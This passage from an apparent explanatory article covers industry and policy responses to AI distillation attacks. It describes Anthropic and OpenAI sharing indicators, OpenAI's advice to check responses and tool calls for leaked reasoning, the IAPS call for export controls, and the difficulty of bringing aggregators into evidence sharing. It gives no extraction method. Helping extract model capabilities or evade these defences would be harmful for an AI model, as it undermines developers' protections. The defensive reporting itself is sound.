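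Anthropic goes further and sends technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. Industry partners corroborated some of its February attributions, but Anthropic hasn't named them or said which cases they helped with. Their help shows that companies compare evidence, but it doesn't show whether one company's indicator has ever exposed a cluster that the recipient would otherwise have missed.

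OpenAI also shares clues about extraction methods with other AI companies. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI advises developers to check both responses and tool calls (the instructions a model sends to other software) for leaked reasoning, and to test every new defence against attacks that worked before. It also recommends that they agree on enforcement standards with their partners. That would help where a cloud company sells the developer's model, since a customer banned by one company could otherwise buy access from the other.

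*AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that industry defences are necessary but insufficient and calls for targeted government intervention. It also argues that large-scale distillation still requires a lot of computing power, so export controls on chips can limit it directly. OpenAI also supports tighter export controls, as well as a law that would let the US government identify and sanction foreign organisations that extract capabilities. Sanctions could cost a company far more than replacing its accounts.

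Aggregators may be the hardest companies to bring into the cross-company comparisons that NSA, CISA and FBI recommend. Those that automatically obscure user metadata may have kept little data that other companies could match against their own, and their customers may have chosen them for that reason.
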